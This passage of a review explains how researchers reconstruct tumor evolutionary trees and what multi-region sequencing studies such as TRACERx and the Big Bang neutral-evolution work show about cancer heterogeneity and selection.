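PhyloWGS, the successor to PhyloSub (Deshwar, Vembu and colleagues, 2015), groups the mutations and builds the tree at the same time, using both point mutations and copy-number alterations. It reports a range of plausible trees. Newer programs handle more data. Pairtree (2022) can use up to 100 samples from one cancer, and Kulman, Kuang and Morris (2024) designed *Orchard* for up to 1,000 mutations because earlier methods became inaccurate beyond about 30. CONIPHER (2023) lists the trees that fit the sum and crossing rules. *Evolutionary characterization of lung cancer metastasis* (2026) describes how the program calculates how badly each tree violates the sum rule when there is measurement error. The researchers then use the tree with the smallest violation.

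Since nobody knows the true tree of a real tumor, tests of accuracy mostly use simulated tumors. In the largest comparison here, *Crowd-sourced benchmarking of single-sample tumor subclonal reconstruction*, Salcedo, Tarabichi and colleagues (2024) ran 31 algorithms on 51 simulated tumors, with one sample from each. Of the 20 algorithms they assessed on identifying truncal mutations, 14 had a median sensitivity and specificity above 80%. The inferred trees were much less reliable. They were most accurate for the trunk and the branches directly above it, while the finer details varied widely. No algorithm was best at everything, and scores depended more on the algorithm than on the tumor.

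Masliakova, Lefever and Vandesompele (2026) ran five publicly available programs with default settings on the same simulated tumors (*Integrative benchmarking and automation of clonal reconstruction of somatic mutations*). SciClone put every mutation into one group. PyClone-VI found more of the truncal mutations than the other programs but also labeled many subclonal ones as truncal. QuantumClone and FastClone found the right number of groups in more than 75% of the tumors.

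Taking more samples doesn't necessarily fix this. *Computational strategies in tumor phylogenetics* (2025) describes simulations in which most of seven tools became less accurate as the numbers of clones and samples increased. Sampling extra regions adds information about the tree, but it also gives the program more measurements to reconcile.

The simulated tumors are also simpler than real ones. Salcedo and colleagues note that their simulator needs better models of a tumor's spatial structure and of ongoing branching within subclones. An algorithm that scores well on simulated tumors may therefore do worse on a patient's tumor.

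### What goes wrong

Low sequencing depth can change the shape of the inferred tree. As a rule of thumb, a program needs about three mutant reads to detect a mutation. At a depth of 30, a mutation in group C produces 2.1 mutant reads on average, so about two-thirds of these mutations go undetected. The detected ones got extra reads by chance, so their average estimated CCF is about 0.35 instead of 0.20. Unless the program corrects for this, the CCFs of A and C seem to add up to 1.05, and the sum rule wrongly puts C inside A.

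Salcedo and colleagues found that almost all the algorithms overestimated how common subclonal mutations were. They recommend at least 32 reads per chromosome copy for a single sample. At a purity of 0.7 and normal copy number, this requires a sequencing depth of about 91 reads, roughly three times the usual average.

Deeper sequencing doesn't help when a subclone fills the whole biopsy. All its mutations then have a CCF of 1 and look truncal, an error researchers call *clonal illusion*. *Clonal replacement and heterogeneity in breast tumors treated with neoadjuvant HER2-targeted therapy* (2019) measured this error in simulated tumors that grew under strong selection. Of the mutations with a CCF above 0.5 in one region, 31% turned out to be clearly subclonal when a second region was sampled. This rose to 36% with two extra regions and 47% with 20. In tumors without selection, sampling a second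 region rarely changed the result.

The position of the samples matters as well as their number. Werner and colleagues (2017) explain in *Detecting truly clonal alterations from multi-region profiling of tumours* that researchers can identify the truly truncal mutations only if they have cells from both sides of the tree's first split. Suppose each sample comes from a single side, with a probability equal to that side's share of the tumor. Five samples will then include both sides about 94% of the time if the sides are equal, but only about 41% of the time if one side makes up 10% of the tumor.

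A later deletion can also remove a mutation, contrary to the infinite sites assumption. In the example above, suppose the founding cell of B lost the chromosome copy that carried a truncal mutation. The mutation would remain in 60% of the cancer cells, with a VAF of about 0.244. A program that missed the deletion would calculate a CCF of 0.70 and assign the mutation to group A. B would then seem to have inherited the mutation, although B's cells are the only cancer cells that lack it.

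In Salcedo and colleagues' simulations, algorithms were least accurate at classifying truncal mutations in regions that some of the cells later lost. The deletions themselves are often detectable. The program that supplied the copy numbers entirely missed 7 of 68 subclonal losses, compared with 25 of 48 subclonal gains. CONIPHER accounts for such deletions with a corrected CCF, which *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx* (2023) defines as the fraction of cancer cells that carry a mutation or probably carried it before a deletion. PhyClone instead can leave mutations that don't fit the tree out of it as outliers.

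## What did sequencing many parts of one tumor show?

Sequencing several parts of the same kidney or lung tumor has usually revealed a branched family tree, with many of the driver mutations on the branches. A single biopsy misses some of these mutations and makes others look as if every cancer cell in the tumor carries them.

The best-known study of this kind, *Intratumor Heterogeneity and Branched Evolution Revealed by Multiregion Sequencing* (Gerlinger, Rowan and colleagues, 2012), examined tumors from four people with advanced clear-cell renal cell carcinoma, the most common kidney cancer. It sequenced the protein-coding DNA of two of them. All four patients were in a trial of everolimus, a drug that slows cell growth by blocking a protein called mTOR. Doctors took biopsies, gave the drug for six weeks, paused it for a week, then removed the kidney.

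### Patient 1

The team analyzed seven regions of the first patient's kidney tumor, one metastasis in the fat around the kidney and two regions of a metastasis in the chest wall. They found 133 mutations that would change a protein, rechecked 42 by another method and discarded the five that failed. Of the remaining 128, 40 were in every region, 59 were in several and 29 were in only one. A single biopsy contained 70 mutations on average, about 55% of the total, and a doctor with only that biopsy could not reliably tell which of the 70 were in every region.

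Shallow sequencing could also make regions look different by missing mutations. To check, the researchers resequenced two kidney regions more than three times as deeply. The first round had missed only 2 of 141 mutations, so most of the differences between regions were real.

The tumor's evolutionary tree had two main branches, one leading to the metastases and the other to most of the kidney tumor. One kidney region, R4, had some mutations from each branch. A cell can't belong to both branches, so R4 probably contained two subclones. Read counts supported this, because mutations shared with the metastases were more common in R4 than mutations shared with the rest of the kidney tumor.

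Some of the differences might matter for treatment. Every kidney region except R4 had a mutation that made mTOR, the drug's target, permanently active. A test based on the activity of 110 genes predicted a good outcome from R4 and the metastases but a poor one from the other kidney regions, so the patient's prognosis would have depended on the biopsy site.

### Three mutations in one gene

*SETD2* encodes an enzyme that chemically marks histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. Every region of Patient 1's tumor had lost one copy of the gene, along with part of chromosome 3. The other copy had three different mutations, which varied by region. The metastases shared a single-letter change. All the kidney regions shared a two-letter deletion, and one of them, R4, also had a mutation that disrupts how the cell edits the gene's RNA.

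At least three lineages had independently acquired mutations that damaged the second copy of the gene. If the cells had inherited the damage from a common ancestor, they would all have the same mutation. When the researchers stained several regions for the histone mark, it was reduced in the cancer cells. The evolution of the same trait in separate lineages by different routes is called *convergent evolution*, though cancer researchers often call it parallel evolution when it happens within one tumor.

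Convergence is evidence of selection because random mutations rarely hit the same gene so often. If 128 mutations landed at random on 20,000 genes of equal size, the probability of any gene collecting three would be below one in a thousand. The true probability is higher because genes vary in length and longer ones collect more mutations. But *SETD2* was already a known driver gene in this cancer, and another, *KDM5C*, also had separate mutations on the two limbs. Of the four known kidney cancer drivers in Patient 1's tumor, only *VHL*, whose loss starts most cancers of this type, had a mutation in every region.

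Patient 2's kidney tumor was similar. Only 37% of its mutations were in every sampled region, and *SETD2* and *PTEN*, which both restrain growth, each had two separate mutations.

### Was the drug responsible?

Both patients took everolimus before surgery, but the drug is unlikely to have caused the branching in Patient 1. Two biopsies taken before treatment, one from the kidney tumor and one from the chest-wall metastasis, already differed in 60% of their mutations, so both branches existed before the first dose. After treatment, 67 of the 71 mutations in the early kidney biopsy were still present in the kidney tumor, and 64 of the 66 in the early chest-wall biopsy were still present in the metastasis.

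R4 is also hard to explain as a product of treatment, because its cells could have descended from those in either early biopsy only if many mutations had reverted to normal. The tumors did not change size on scans during the six weeks, so the drug is unlikely to have killed some subclones and let others replace them.

### Ten kidney tumors

In *Genomic architecture and evolution of clear cell renal cell carcinomas* (2014), Gerlinger, Horswell and colleagues added eight more tumors to the first two, for a total of 79 samples. All ten tumors had branched evolutionary trees, including those from three patients who had received no drug. On average, 67% of a tumor's protein-changing mutations were missing from at least one region (range 28% to 92%).

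Among the drivers, 36 of 49 mutations (73%) and 57 of 76 copy-number alterations (75%) were also subclonal. The loss of part of chromosome 3 and the inactivation of *VHL* were on the trunk in all ten tumors. *PBRM1*, which helps package DNA, was mutated in six tumors, and in three of them a mutation was on the trunk. All other driver mutations were on branches.

Surveys that take one biopsy per patient can badly underestimate how many tumors contain a given driver mutation. *TP53* mutations were in 6% of the samples but in four of the ten tumors. An earlier survey that took one biopsy from each of 102 similar tumors found them in 5%. Ten tumors are too few for a reliable percentage, but single biopsies clearly give an underestimate.

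The clonal illusion described earlier was common. When a region contained a driver from one of the branches, the driver appeared to be in all of that region's cancer cells 71% of the time. Gerlinger and colleagues suggest that physical barriers may keep subclones apart in a solid tumor, and that many drivers may give too small an advantage for a selective sweep to finish.

### The TRACERx kidney study

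The larger studies come mostly from TRACERx (Tracking Cancer Evolution through Therapy), a British research program that follows patients from surgery onward. For its kidney arm, *Deterministic Evolutionary Trajectories Influence Primary Tumor Growth* (Turajlic, Xu and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 1,206 regions of 106 tumors from 101 patients. The study sequenced only about 110 suspected driver genes, but at a depth of roughly 600 reads.

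In the median tumor, half the drivers were subclonal, compared with 73 to 75% in the earlier study. That study included only large or advanced tumors and pooled all their drivers, so a few highly branched tumors could raise the overall percentage. Tumors varied widely, from some with no subclonal drivers to one with 13.5 for every truncal driver.

Parallel evolution appeared in 13% of the untreated tumors, and one tumor had ten different *SETD2* mutations. After allowing for how often each gene mutates and how many samples they had taken, the researchers found more repeated mutations in *SETD2*, *BAP1* and *PTEN* than expected by chance.

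Turajlic and colleagues then sorted the tumors into seven types by their drivers and the order in which these arose. The last column gives the average time from surgery until the cancer returned or grew, where they reported one.

| Type | Drivers and tree | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple truncal drivers | At least two of *BAP1*, *PBRM1*, *SETD2* and *PTEN* on the trunk; about 5 clones | 4.7 months |
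| *BAP1*-driven | *BAP1* is the only driver mutation besides *VHL* in its subclone; few clones | 5.9 months |
| *VHL* intact | Few driver mutations but many chromosome changes | 4.5 months |
| *PBRM1*, then *SETD2* | Often several separate *SETD2* mutations; more than 10 clones on average | 11.7 months |
| *PBRM1*, then PI3K | Later mutations in PI3K, a growth-signaling pathway | Less abnormal-looking cells |
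| *PBRM1*, then chromosome changes | Later gains and losses of DNA in subclones | Less abnormal-looking cells |
| *VHL* only | No other driver mutations; little branching | Mostly small, early tumors |

The most branched tumors progressed more slowly than three of the less branched types. Tumors with multiple truncal drivers were about as large as the heavily branched ones, averaging 107 and 105 millimeters respectively, but they seem to have grown faster. In 29 tumors with whole-genome data, the median time from the cells' last common ancestor to diagnosis was 28 years when *VHL* was the only truncal driver mutation, and 5 years when there was one additional truncal driver. The shorter time is consistent with a sweep by a very fit lineage that left little time for new branches.

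These types are provisional. The researchers couldn't place 37 cases in any of them, the groups were small, and the differences in time to progression were not statistically significant.

The evidence linking branching to prognosis is mixed. Patients whose tumors had above-median heterogeneity progressed at 2.4 times the rate of the others, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for known risk factors. In a larger American data set, an association remained after adjustment for stage and grade, with a ratio of 1.5.

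Low heterogeneity occurs both in small tumors that have barely evolved and in aggressive ones after a sweep. The amount of chromosome change helps tell them apart. Among the patients whose cancer progressed, progression was rapid in six of the nine whose tumors had low heterogeneity but many chromosome changes, compared with five of the other 28.

### The TRACERx lung study

*The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx* covers 1,644 tumor regions from 421 patients with non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer. The 401 tumors for which the researchers could build an evolutionary tree had an average of 4.2 truncal and 2.8 subclonal driver mutations, so about 40% of the driver mutations were subclonal.

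In lung cancer, the best predictor of whether the cancer would return was a recent subclonal expansion, meaning that a subclone at the tip of the evolutionary tree had grown to fill much of a region. Patients with above-median expansion relapsed or died at 1.7 times the rate of the others, and at 1.5 times the rate after adjustment for stage, age, smoking and other factors. Variation in copy number between a tumor's regions and genome doubling in a subclone were weaker predictors. The proportion of a tumor's mutations that were subclonal did not predict recurrence.

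### Which subclones form metastases?

*Comprehensive Profiling of Primary and Metastatic ccRCC* compares four regions of one patient's primary kidney tumor with a growth in a large vein and four metastases in the lungs. The vein growth and all four metastases had chromosomes like those of only one of the four regions. A biopsy of any of the other three would have missed the part of the tumor most closely related to the metastases.

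A second TRACERx kidney paper, *Tracking Cancer Evolution Reveals Constrained Routes to Metastases* (Turajlic, Xu and colleagues, 2018), examined this on a larger scale, using 575 primary and 335 metastatic samples from 100 patients. In the 38 patients from the main TRACERx kidney cohort, 87% of the changes within metastases were in all the cells, compared with 32% in the primary tumors. Metastases were therefore much more uniform, as one would expect if each grew from one or a few migrating cells.

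About half of the 253 clones in those 38 patients were subclonal in the primary tumor and absent from the sampled metastases. Another 85 were either subclonal in the primary tumor but present in every cancer cell of a metastasis, or found only in a metastasis. These 85 had no more mutations than the clones absent from the sampled metastases, but more of their genome had been gained or lost.

Turajlic and colleagues call the 85 clones "selected", which may be an overstatement. A cell that founds a metastasis passes on all its mutations, whether or not they helped it travel. They have better evidence of selection for one change, the loss of part of chromosome 9, which was more common in the successful clones than would be expected of a passenger change. Patients whose metastasizing clone had this loss also died sooner.

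Findings on lung cancer have changed as researchers have taken more samples. *The evolution of non-small cell lung cancer metastases in TRACERx* (2023) reported on 126 patients. According to the commentary *Predicting the next move*, 75% of their metastases split off after the last clonal sweep in the primary tumor. Most metastases each grew from a single clone, and they were more likely to come from the primary tumor than from another metastasis.

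*Evolutionary characterization of lung cancer metastasis*, published in 2026, follows 24 patients from surgery to autopsy. The team sequenced an average of 16 metastatic regions per patient, compared with 1.7 in the 2023 study. In 15 of the 24 patients, more than one subclone from the primary tumor founded metastases. Sixty percent of the metastases came from other metastases, and 38% came directly from the primary tumor.

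The researchers inferred these routes from the family trees and used scans as an independent check. Metastases traced to the primary tumor first appeared a median of 272 days after surgery, and those traced to other metastases appeared after 745 days, which is the order expected if the routes are correct. Better sampling may not explain the whole difference from the 2023 results. All 24 patients had died, many with widespread disease, so their metastases had had more time to spread further.

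As in the kidney, the subclones that founded metastases had more copy-number alterations than those that didn't, but not more driver mutations. The difference was clearest for metastases outside the chest. Metastases also continued to evolve after they formed, and 27% of the driver mutations in these patients were found only in metastases.

The TRACERx kidney researchers have also begun to track cell-to-cell differences that mutations do not explain, in *Tracking Nongenetic Evolution from Primary to Metastatic ccRCC* (Fernández-Sanromán, Fendler and colleagues, 2025).

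### How much depends on the number of samples?

A routine biopsy may contain as little as 0.0005% of a tumor, according to *Deciphering Tumour Heterogeneity*, a 2022 review. In the TRACERx kidney study, 20 tumors had at least 15 samples each. On average, it took two samples to find half of a tumor's known drivers and seven to find three-quarters. Tumors with above-median heterogeneity needed eight to reach three-quarters, and in some of the most branched tumors eight samples would still miss many drivers. These numbers are probably too low, because drivers missed by every sample weren't counted. In seven of the ten tumors in the 2014 study, each additional sample still revealed new mutations.

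The share of drivers that appear subclonal also tends to rise with the number of samples:

| Patients | Samples per primary tumor | Subclonal drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 34 kidney patients, New York (Turajlic and colleagues) | 1 | 11% |
| 26 kidney patients, Spain (same study) | about 3 | 31% |
| 38 kidney patients, TRACERx (same study) | about 12 | 53% |
| 421 lung patients (*The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx*) | 3 to 4 | 40% |

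The laboratories also stored and sequenced tissue from the three kidney groups differently, so sampling may not explain the whole gap. But sampling is still a good reason to be wary of ranking cancers by how branched they are.

In the TRACERx studies, kidney cancer looks somewhat more branched than lung cancer, with about half of its drivers subclonal, compared with 40% in lung cancer. But the kidney tumors also had about three times as many samples each on average, and the two studies covered different genes. Branching varies much more among kidney tumors than between the two cancer types. Kidney tumors with only a *VHL* mutation have hardly branched, while those with *PBRM1* mutations followed by *SETD2* mutations can have more than 20 clones.

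Comparing cancers by all their mutations, rather than by their drivers, can be misleading. In the 2026 lung study, 83% of the mutations tobacco caused in smokers were truncal. A smoker's lung tumor can therefore have a very long trunk and as many branches as a tumor with few truncal mutations.

### Branches and fitness

Cell lineages branch with or without selection, so a branched tree does not show that any branch is fitter than another. In a solid tumor, related cells tend to stay close together, so a subclone may fill a region only because its founder got there first.

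Researchers usually identify driver mutations from their record in other tumors, so a known driver found on a branch may have no effect in this tumor. A subclone's large size also doesn't show which of its mutations made it grow. In the lung study, 89% of the subclones that had expanded to fill a region had further subclones inside them, so a later mutation may have caused the growth and carried the earlier ones along.

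Repeated mutations in the same gene, such as *SETD2*, are much harder to explain by chance. They are good evidence that selection favored losing that gene in those tumors, but most branches have no such repetition.

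## Could most of the diversity arise without selection?

Neutral evolution can make a tumor genetically diverse, and three studies from 2015 and 2016 argued that it explains most of the diversity that sequencing finds in some tumors. On this view, selection acts mostly before the tumor's main expansion begins.

### A single expansion

Andrea Sottoriva, Christina Curtis, Darryl Shibata and others proposed in *A Big Bang model of human colorectal tumor growth* (2015) that a tumor grows in a single, nearly neutral expansion. According to Stanford Medicine's *Big Bang model of colon cancer identifies role time plays* (2015), how common a mutation becomes depends more on when it arises than on its fitness.

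Suppose a new driver mutation appears in one cell of a tumor when the tumor has a million cells, and a surgeon removes the tumor when it has a billion. If no cells die, that growth takes only about ten rounds of division. A growth advantage of 5% per round multiplies the new lineage's share by 1.05^10, or about 1.6, so the driver ends up in about 1.6 cells per million. A mutation that gives no advantage but arose when the tumor had eight cells ends up in about one cell in eight.

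The argument is much weaker if most of the new cells die. A tumor that grows by only 1% per generation needs nearly 700 generations to go from a million cells to a billion. In that time, a lineage with a 5% advantage can take over almost the whole tumor, provided it survives its first few generations.

The evidence for the model came from a study of 349 glands from 15 colorectal tumors, which Sottoriva and colleagues summarize in their 2017 review. Colorectal tumors, like the healthy colon, consist of tiny glands. The cells in a gland share recent ancestors, so a single gland is a much cleaner sample of one lineage than an ordinary biopsy. The researchers took glands from opposite sides of each tumor and compared their mutations and copy-number alterations.

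The researchers found diverse glands throughout the tumors and no sign of a recent selective sweep, which would have made the glands nearly identical. Some subclonal alterations appeared in glands from opposite sides of a tumor but were missing from other glands nearby. Probably these alterations arose when the tumor was still tiny, and the cells carrying them moved apart as it grew.

The team tested whether one expansion could produce such patterns by simulating tumors growing in three dimensions and fitting the simulations to each patient's data with *approximate Bayesian computation*. The program tries values for unknowns such as the mutation rate, simulates a tumor with them, and keeps the values if the result resembles the real data. After millions of attempts, the values it has kept show the plausible range. The method can only select from histories the simulation can produce, so a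 good fit doesn't rule out other kinds of history.

Subclones were typically mixed in the carcinomas but not in the benign adenomas, which also led to the claim that some tumors are "born to be bad". Cells that scatter early may already have the abnormal mobility needed to invade other tissue later, so a tumor's potential for malignancy might be set long before anyone can detect the tumor. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the early movement from tumors that surgeons had already removed, and fifteen tumors are too few to show that mixing predicts patients' outcomes.

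### Deriving the 1/*f* curve

Few patients have dozens of glands sequenced, so a test that worked on one ordinary biopsy would be far more useful. *Functional versus non-functional intratumor heterogeneity in cancer* (Williams, Werner and colleagues, 2016) describes a test that needs only the variant allele frequencies (VAFs) from a single sample.

The test relies on the link between a mutation's age and its frequency. Suppose no cells die and each new cell gains one mutation. The first round of division produces two new mutations, each of which will be in half of the tumor's cells. The second produces four, each in a quarter of the cells, and the third produces eight, each in an eighth. The number of mutations therefore doubles each time the frequency halves.

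The general formula takes five steps:

1. The tumor starts from one cell and grows exponentially. Only a fraction *β* of divisions leave two surviving daughters and so add a cell. Reaching *N* cells therefore takes (*N* − 1)/*β* divisions.
2. Each division creates *μ* new mutations per copy of the genome. If a cell has *π* copies, normally two, the tumor has accumulated *πμ*(*N* − 1)/*β* mutations by the time it has *N* cells.
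3. A new mutation is on one of the *πN* genome copies in the tumor, so its frequency is *f* = 1/(*πN*). It stays at that frequency, on average, because all lineages grow at the same rate. Every mutation that arose earlier has a higher frequency.
4. Rearranging step 3 gives *N* = 1/(*πf*). Putting this into step 2 gives the number of mutations with a frequency of at least *f*, which is *M*(*f*) = (*μ*/*β*)(1/*f* − *π*).
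5. A truncal mutation on one copy of the genome has the highest expected frequency, *f*max = 1/*π*, which is 0.5 for cells with two copies. The formula therefore becomes

*M*(*f*) = (*μ*/*β*)(1/*f* − 1/*f*max).

Here *f* is the VAF in a sample of pure cancer cells, and *M*(*f*) counts only subclonal mutations. Williams and colleagues call *μ*/*β* the *effective mutation rate*. When many cells die, it is higher than the true rate per division, because the tumor goes through more divisions, and so collects more mutations, for each cell it adds.

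If *μ*/*β* is 10, the number of mutations with VAFs between 0.12 and 0.24 should be

*M*(0.12) − *M*(0.24) = 10 × (1/0.12 − 1/0.24) = 10 × (8.33 − 4.17) ≈ 42.

The *f*max term cancels out. The same calculation works for other ranges, and step 3 gives the size of the tumor when the mutations arose:

| VAF | Expected mutations if *μ*/*β* = 10 | Number of cells when they arose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.48 | 21 | 1 to 2 |
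| 0.12 to 0.24 | 42 | 2 to 4 |
| 0.06 to 0.12 | 83 | 4 to 8 |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 5,000 | 250 to 500 |

The cell numbers in the last column assume that no cells die. With heavy cell death, the tumor may have had many more cells at each stage, most of which left no descendants. Either way, the mutations that ordinary sequencing can detect arose very early in a neutral tumor's growth. The equation thus expresses the Big Bang model's claim that most detectable diversity arises early.

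### 323 of 904 cancers

According to the formula, a graph of *M*(*f*) against 1/*f* should be a straight line with a slope of *μ*/*β*. Williams and colleagues checked this in 904 tumors of 14 types. They measured the fit with *R*², the proportion of the variation in the counts that a straight line explains, and classified a tumor as neutral if *R*² was at least 0.98.

The test uses only mutations with VAFs from 0.12 to 0.24, because sequencing misses many rarer mutations and truncal mutations can contaminate the counts at higher frequencies. For example, a truncal mutation on one of four chromosome copies has a VAF of 0.25 in a pure sample. *Multi-region sequencing unveils novel actionable targets and spatial heterogeneity*, which applied the test to esophageal cancers, also requires at least 12 mutations in that range and a purity above 0.5.

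A large, fitter subclone should bend the line, because its founder's mutations cluster at one variant allele frequency (VAF). In one of the team's simulations, a lineage with a 65% fitness advantage appeared when the tumor had 80 cells and produced a clear second peak at a VAF of about 0.2.

Of the 904 tumors, 323 (35.7%) fitted the neutral line. Williams and colleagues describe this as "more than one-third" in their main text but as about 30% in their abstract. Some later summaries, such as *Understanding Intratumor Heterogeneity and Evolution in NSCLC and Potential New Therapeutic Approach*, repeat the lower figure.

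Selection may still have shaped the third of cancers that fit the neutral curve. The test covers only growth after the last common ancestor of the sampled cells, and that ancestor may have inherited several drivers from earlier sweeps. It also covers only the sampled piece of tumor. If a fitter subclone has filled that piece, its driver looks truncal, and later mutations may follow the neutral curve perfectly. Williams and colleagues therefore distinguish "local" from "global" neutrality and say that only samples from several places can establish global neutrality.

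A subclone must also be large to affect the test. In a pure sample with normal copy number, VAFs of 0.12 to 0.24 correspond to mutations in 24 to 48% of the cancer cells. A driver in 5% of the cells falls below that range, however fast its lineage is growing. *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies* (Bozic, Paterson and Waclaw, 2019) argues that the test overestimates the number of neutral tumors for a related reason. *Signatures of neutral evolution in exponentially growing tumors* lists other objections, including that selection could also produce a straight line.

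A poor fit does not show that selection was at work in the other 581 tumors, either. In simulations, a subclone that mutates ten times as fast as its neighbors but grows no faster also bends the line. An error in copy number can bend it too.

Another difficulty is that the slopes imply effective rates of between one mutation per million and one per ten million letters of DNA per division, while an earlier estimate of the true rate was about one per billion. Williams and colleagues explain the gap by cell death. If the earlier estimate is right and cell death explains the whole gap, *β* must be between 0.001 and 0.01, which means that no more than one division in a hundred adds a lasting cell. But a tumor that loses so many cells takes hundreds of generations to grow, and the Big Bang argument is strongest when there are few generations. If the true mutation rate is higher in tumors, less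 cell death is needed to explain the gap. The slope alone can't show how much each contributes, because it gives only the ratio of *μ* to *β*.

### 286 samples from one liver tumor

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *Extremely high genetic diversity in a single tumor*, took the opposite approach and densely sampled one tumor, a liver cancer 3.5 centimeters across from a 75-year-old man with hepatitis B. They cut a slice one millimeter thick through the middle and punched out 286 samples of about 20,000 cells each. They sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 23 samples, then tested all 286 for the mutations that varied among those 23.

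The researchers found 269 mutations. They confirmed 209 as present throughout the tumor and 35 as present in only some samples, and set aside the other 25 as uncertain. All six likely drivers were among the 209 shared mutations, as the Big Bang model would predict. The 35 variable mutations divided the 23 sequenced samples into 20 genetically distinct groups, 18 of which contained only one sample each.

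Ling and colleagues treated neutral growth as the null hypothesis, which they would reject only if the data contradicted it. Population geneticists often use the same approach for wild species. If all subclones grow at the same rate, most variable mutations should be rare, a few moderately common and hardly any very common:

| Frequency across the 286 samples | Mutations found | Mutations expected under neutrality |
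|---|---|---|
| Up to 4.3% | 26 | 26.0 |
| 4.3 to 8.7% | 7 | 4.7 |
| 8.7 to 13.0% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 13.0 to 17.4% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Above 17.4% | 0 | 1.9 |

The match is good, and a statistical test found no significant difference (*P* = 0.87). But it is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers set the growth parameter so that the expected total for all but the rarest group was nine, the number they had found. The expected 26 in the rarest group is the remainder of the 35. In effect, the test compares how nine mutations are spread over the higher frequencies.

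With nine mutations, the test could detect only strong selection. Ling and colleagues calculate that they would have rejected neutrality if one of the 35 mutations had reached 90%, or if three had reached 50%. The test would not have detected a subclone that a modest advantage had taken from 5% to 15%. It also covered only point mutations. The samples averaged 23.6 copy-number alterations each, but the researchers did not test these for selection because too little was known about how often such changes arise.

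The paper's best-known result, that the tumor contained more than 100 million different mutations in its coding DNA, is an estimate from the neutral model, not a direct observation. In that model, the number of mutations with a frequency above *x* is about 0.41/*x* for this tumor, again a 1/*f* curve. In a tumor with a billion cells, the rarest mutations have a frequency of around one in a billion, which gives about 400 million mutations. Four versions of the calculation, with different assumptions about growth, gave totals of the same order of magnitude for a tumor with a million cells. The number of rare mutations in the sequencing reads also roughly matched the team's simulations, except among the very rarest, where sequencing errors are common.

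Ling and colleagues argue that diversity under selection would usually be orders of magnitude lower, which seems too strong a claim for a growing tumor. Their simulations assume 0.03 new coding mutations per cell division. Growth from half a billion cells to a billion requires at least half a billion divisions, which would create about 15 million new mutations at that rate. Selection would not have had time to remove most of them, whatever its earlier effects. The frequencies of the common mutations are therefore better evidence for neutrality than the total number of mutations.

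The total still matters for treatment, because one of the rare mutations may protect its cell from a drug. Diversity also builds up early. Ling and colleagues assumed that a lineage gains two coding mutations while a tumor grows to 100,000 cells, a size too small for scans to detect. In their growth models, two random cells from such a tumor differ in their coding DNA at least 86% of the time.

They offer two reasons why selection might achieve so little in a solid tumor. Around 99% of the mutations are each in fewer than 100 cells, and chance largely determines whether lineages that small survive. Cells in a solid tumor also tend to stay where they are, so a fitter cell is soon surrounded by its own descendants and competes mainly with them. Leukemia cells circulate and are less restricted in this way, so selective sweeps should be easier in leukemia. In a solid tumor, a drug might remove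 the restriction by killing neighboring cells and opening up space.

The map of the tumor fits this explanation. Subclones formed separate sectors that spread outward, with newer subclones on the outer edge of older ones. In colorectal tumors, by contrast, subclones were scattered across distant regions. *The spatial organization of intra-tumour heterogeneity and evolutionary trajectories of metastases*, a study of nine liver cancers, also found that neighboring regions were often closely related, and drew the same contrast with colorectal tumors. Neutral growth therefore does not require subclones to mix.

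One tumor also can't represent all liver cancers. *Clonal evolution in gastrointestinal cancers*, a 2026 review, discusses this study alongside later ones that found several modes of evolution, including sudden bursts of copy-number change, and concludes that no single model fits.

### What DNA methylation adds

More recent support for the Big Bang model comes from *DNA methylation*, the attachment of small chemical tags called methyl groups to DNA. Cells copy the pattern of tags when they divide, but they make mistakes much more often than when they copy the DNA sequence. These mistakes accumulate like mutations, so researchers can use them to estimate how many divisions separate two groups of cells.

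Williams and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used this approach in colorectal cancer and found that opposite sides of a tumor appeared to be the same age, as they should if both date from one expansion. *Fluctuating DNA methylation sites encode colorectal tumour growth history* (Manojlovic, Gabbutt and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of sites to estimate how fast the expansion happened. Shibata worked on both studies and on the original Big Bang work, so the two studies are not fully independent confirmation.

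The 2026 study examined seven carcinomas and three adenomas. The researchers took eight glands from each tumor, divided between two opposite sides, and measured methylation at about 850,000 sites per gland. They selected nearly 1,200 *fluctuating* sites, where methylation comes and goes over months or years, because slower sites would record too little of a tumor's history and much faster ones would overwrite it.

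In all ten tumors, glands from opposite sides differed more than glands from the same side. The ratio of opposite-side to same-side differences ranged from 1.12 to 4.71, with a median of 2.24. The researchers again used approximate Bayesian computation to compare these patterns with simulated tumors that began as one gland and grew as glands split in two.

The simulations support the idea that the diversity between glands comes mainly from the tumor's expansion, rather than building up later as cells inside established glands die and are replaced. Such turnover makes all the glands drift apart at the same rate, so it should obscure the difference between the two sides. When the researchers added a turnover phase equal to 30% of the simulation, the median ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.04, even further from the 2.24 in the real tumors.

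The study also roughly estimates how long the expansion lasted. If each gland splits at a rate Φ per stem cell division, a tumor takes about ln(*N*)/Φ divisions to reach *N* glands. One of the slowest-growing carcinomas was three centimeters across and contained roughly eight million glands. Its estimated rate was 0.22, which gives a little over 70 divisions. The fastest-growing tumor needed about 10. If stem cells divide between once a week and once a month, the expansions lasted from several months to several years. But the estimates for individual tumors are very uncertain, and their ranges overlap heavily.

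The results are less informative about the mixing of subclones. Glands on the same side were consistently more alike, which suggests that the two sides separated early and that most lineages stayed on their own side. Some subclones may still have spread across both sides undetected, because the study measured average differences between glands and did not trace individual subclones.

Manojlovic and colleagues learned least about selection. Their model included driver mutations with advantages of up to 20%, but the data barely narrowed the range of possible values. Stronger selection and more frequent drivers had similar, small effects on the methylation patterns, and differences in growth and methylation rates obscured both. The patterns are therefore consistent with neutral growth between glands, but they don't exclude weak or moderate selection within them. A related method has detected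 subclonal sweeps in white blood cell cancers, and the researchers suggest that denser sampling inside glands could make a similar test possible in solid tumors.

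## How can selection be detected, and how common is it?

Passing the 1/*f* test is weak evidence that a tumor is evolving neutrally. Critics began objecting in 2017, and *Nature Genetics* published three critical letters in December 2018. Both sides now have better methods, but they still disagree about how many tumors show selection after their main expansion begins.

### Tumors with selection that pass the test

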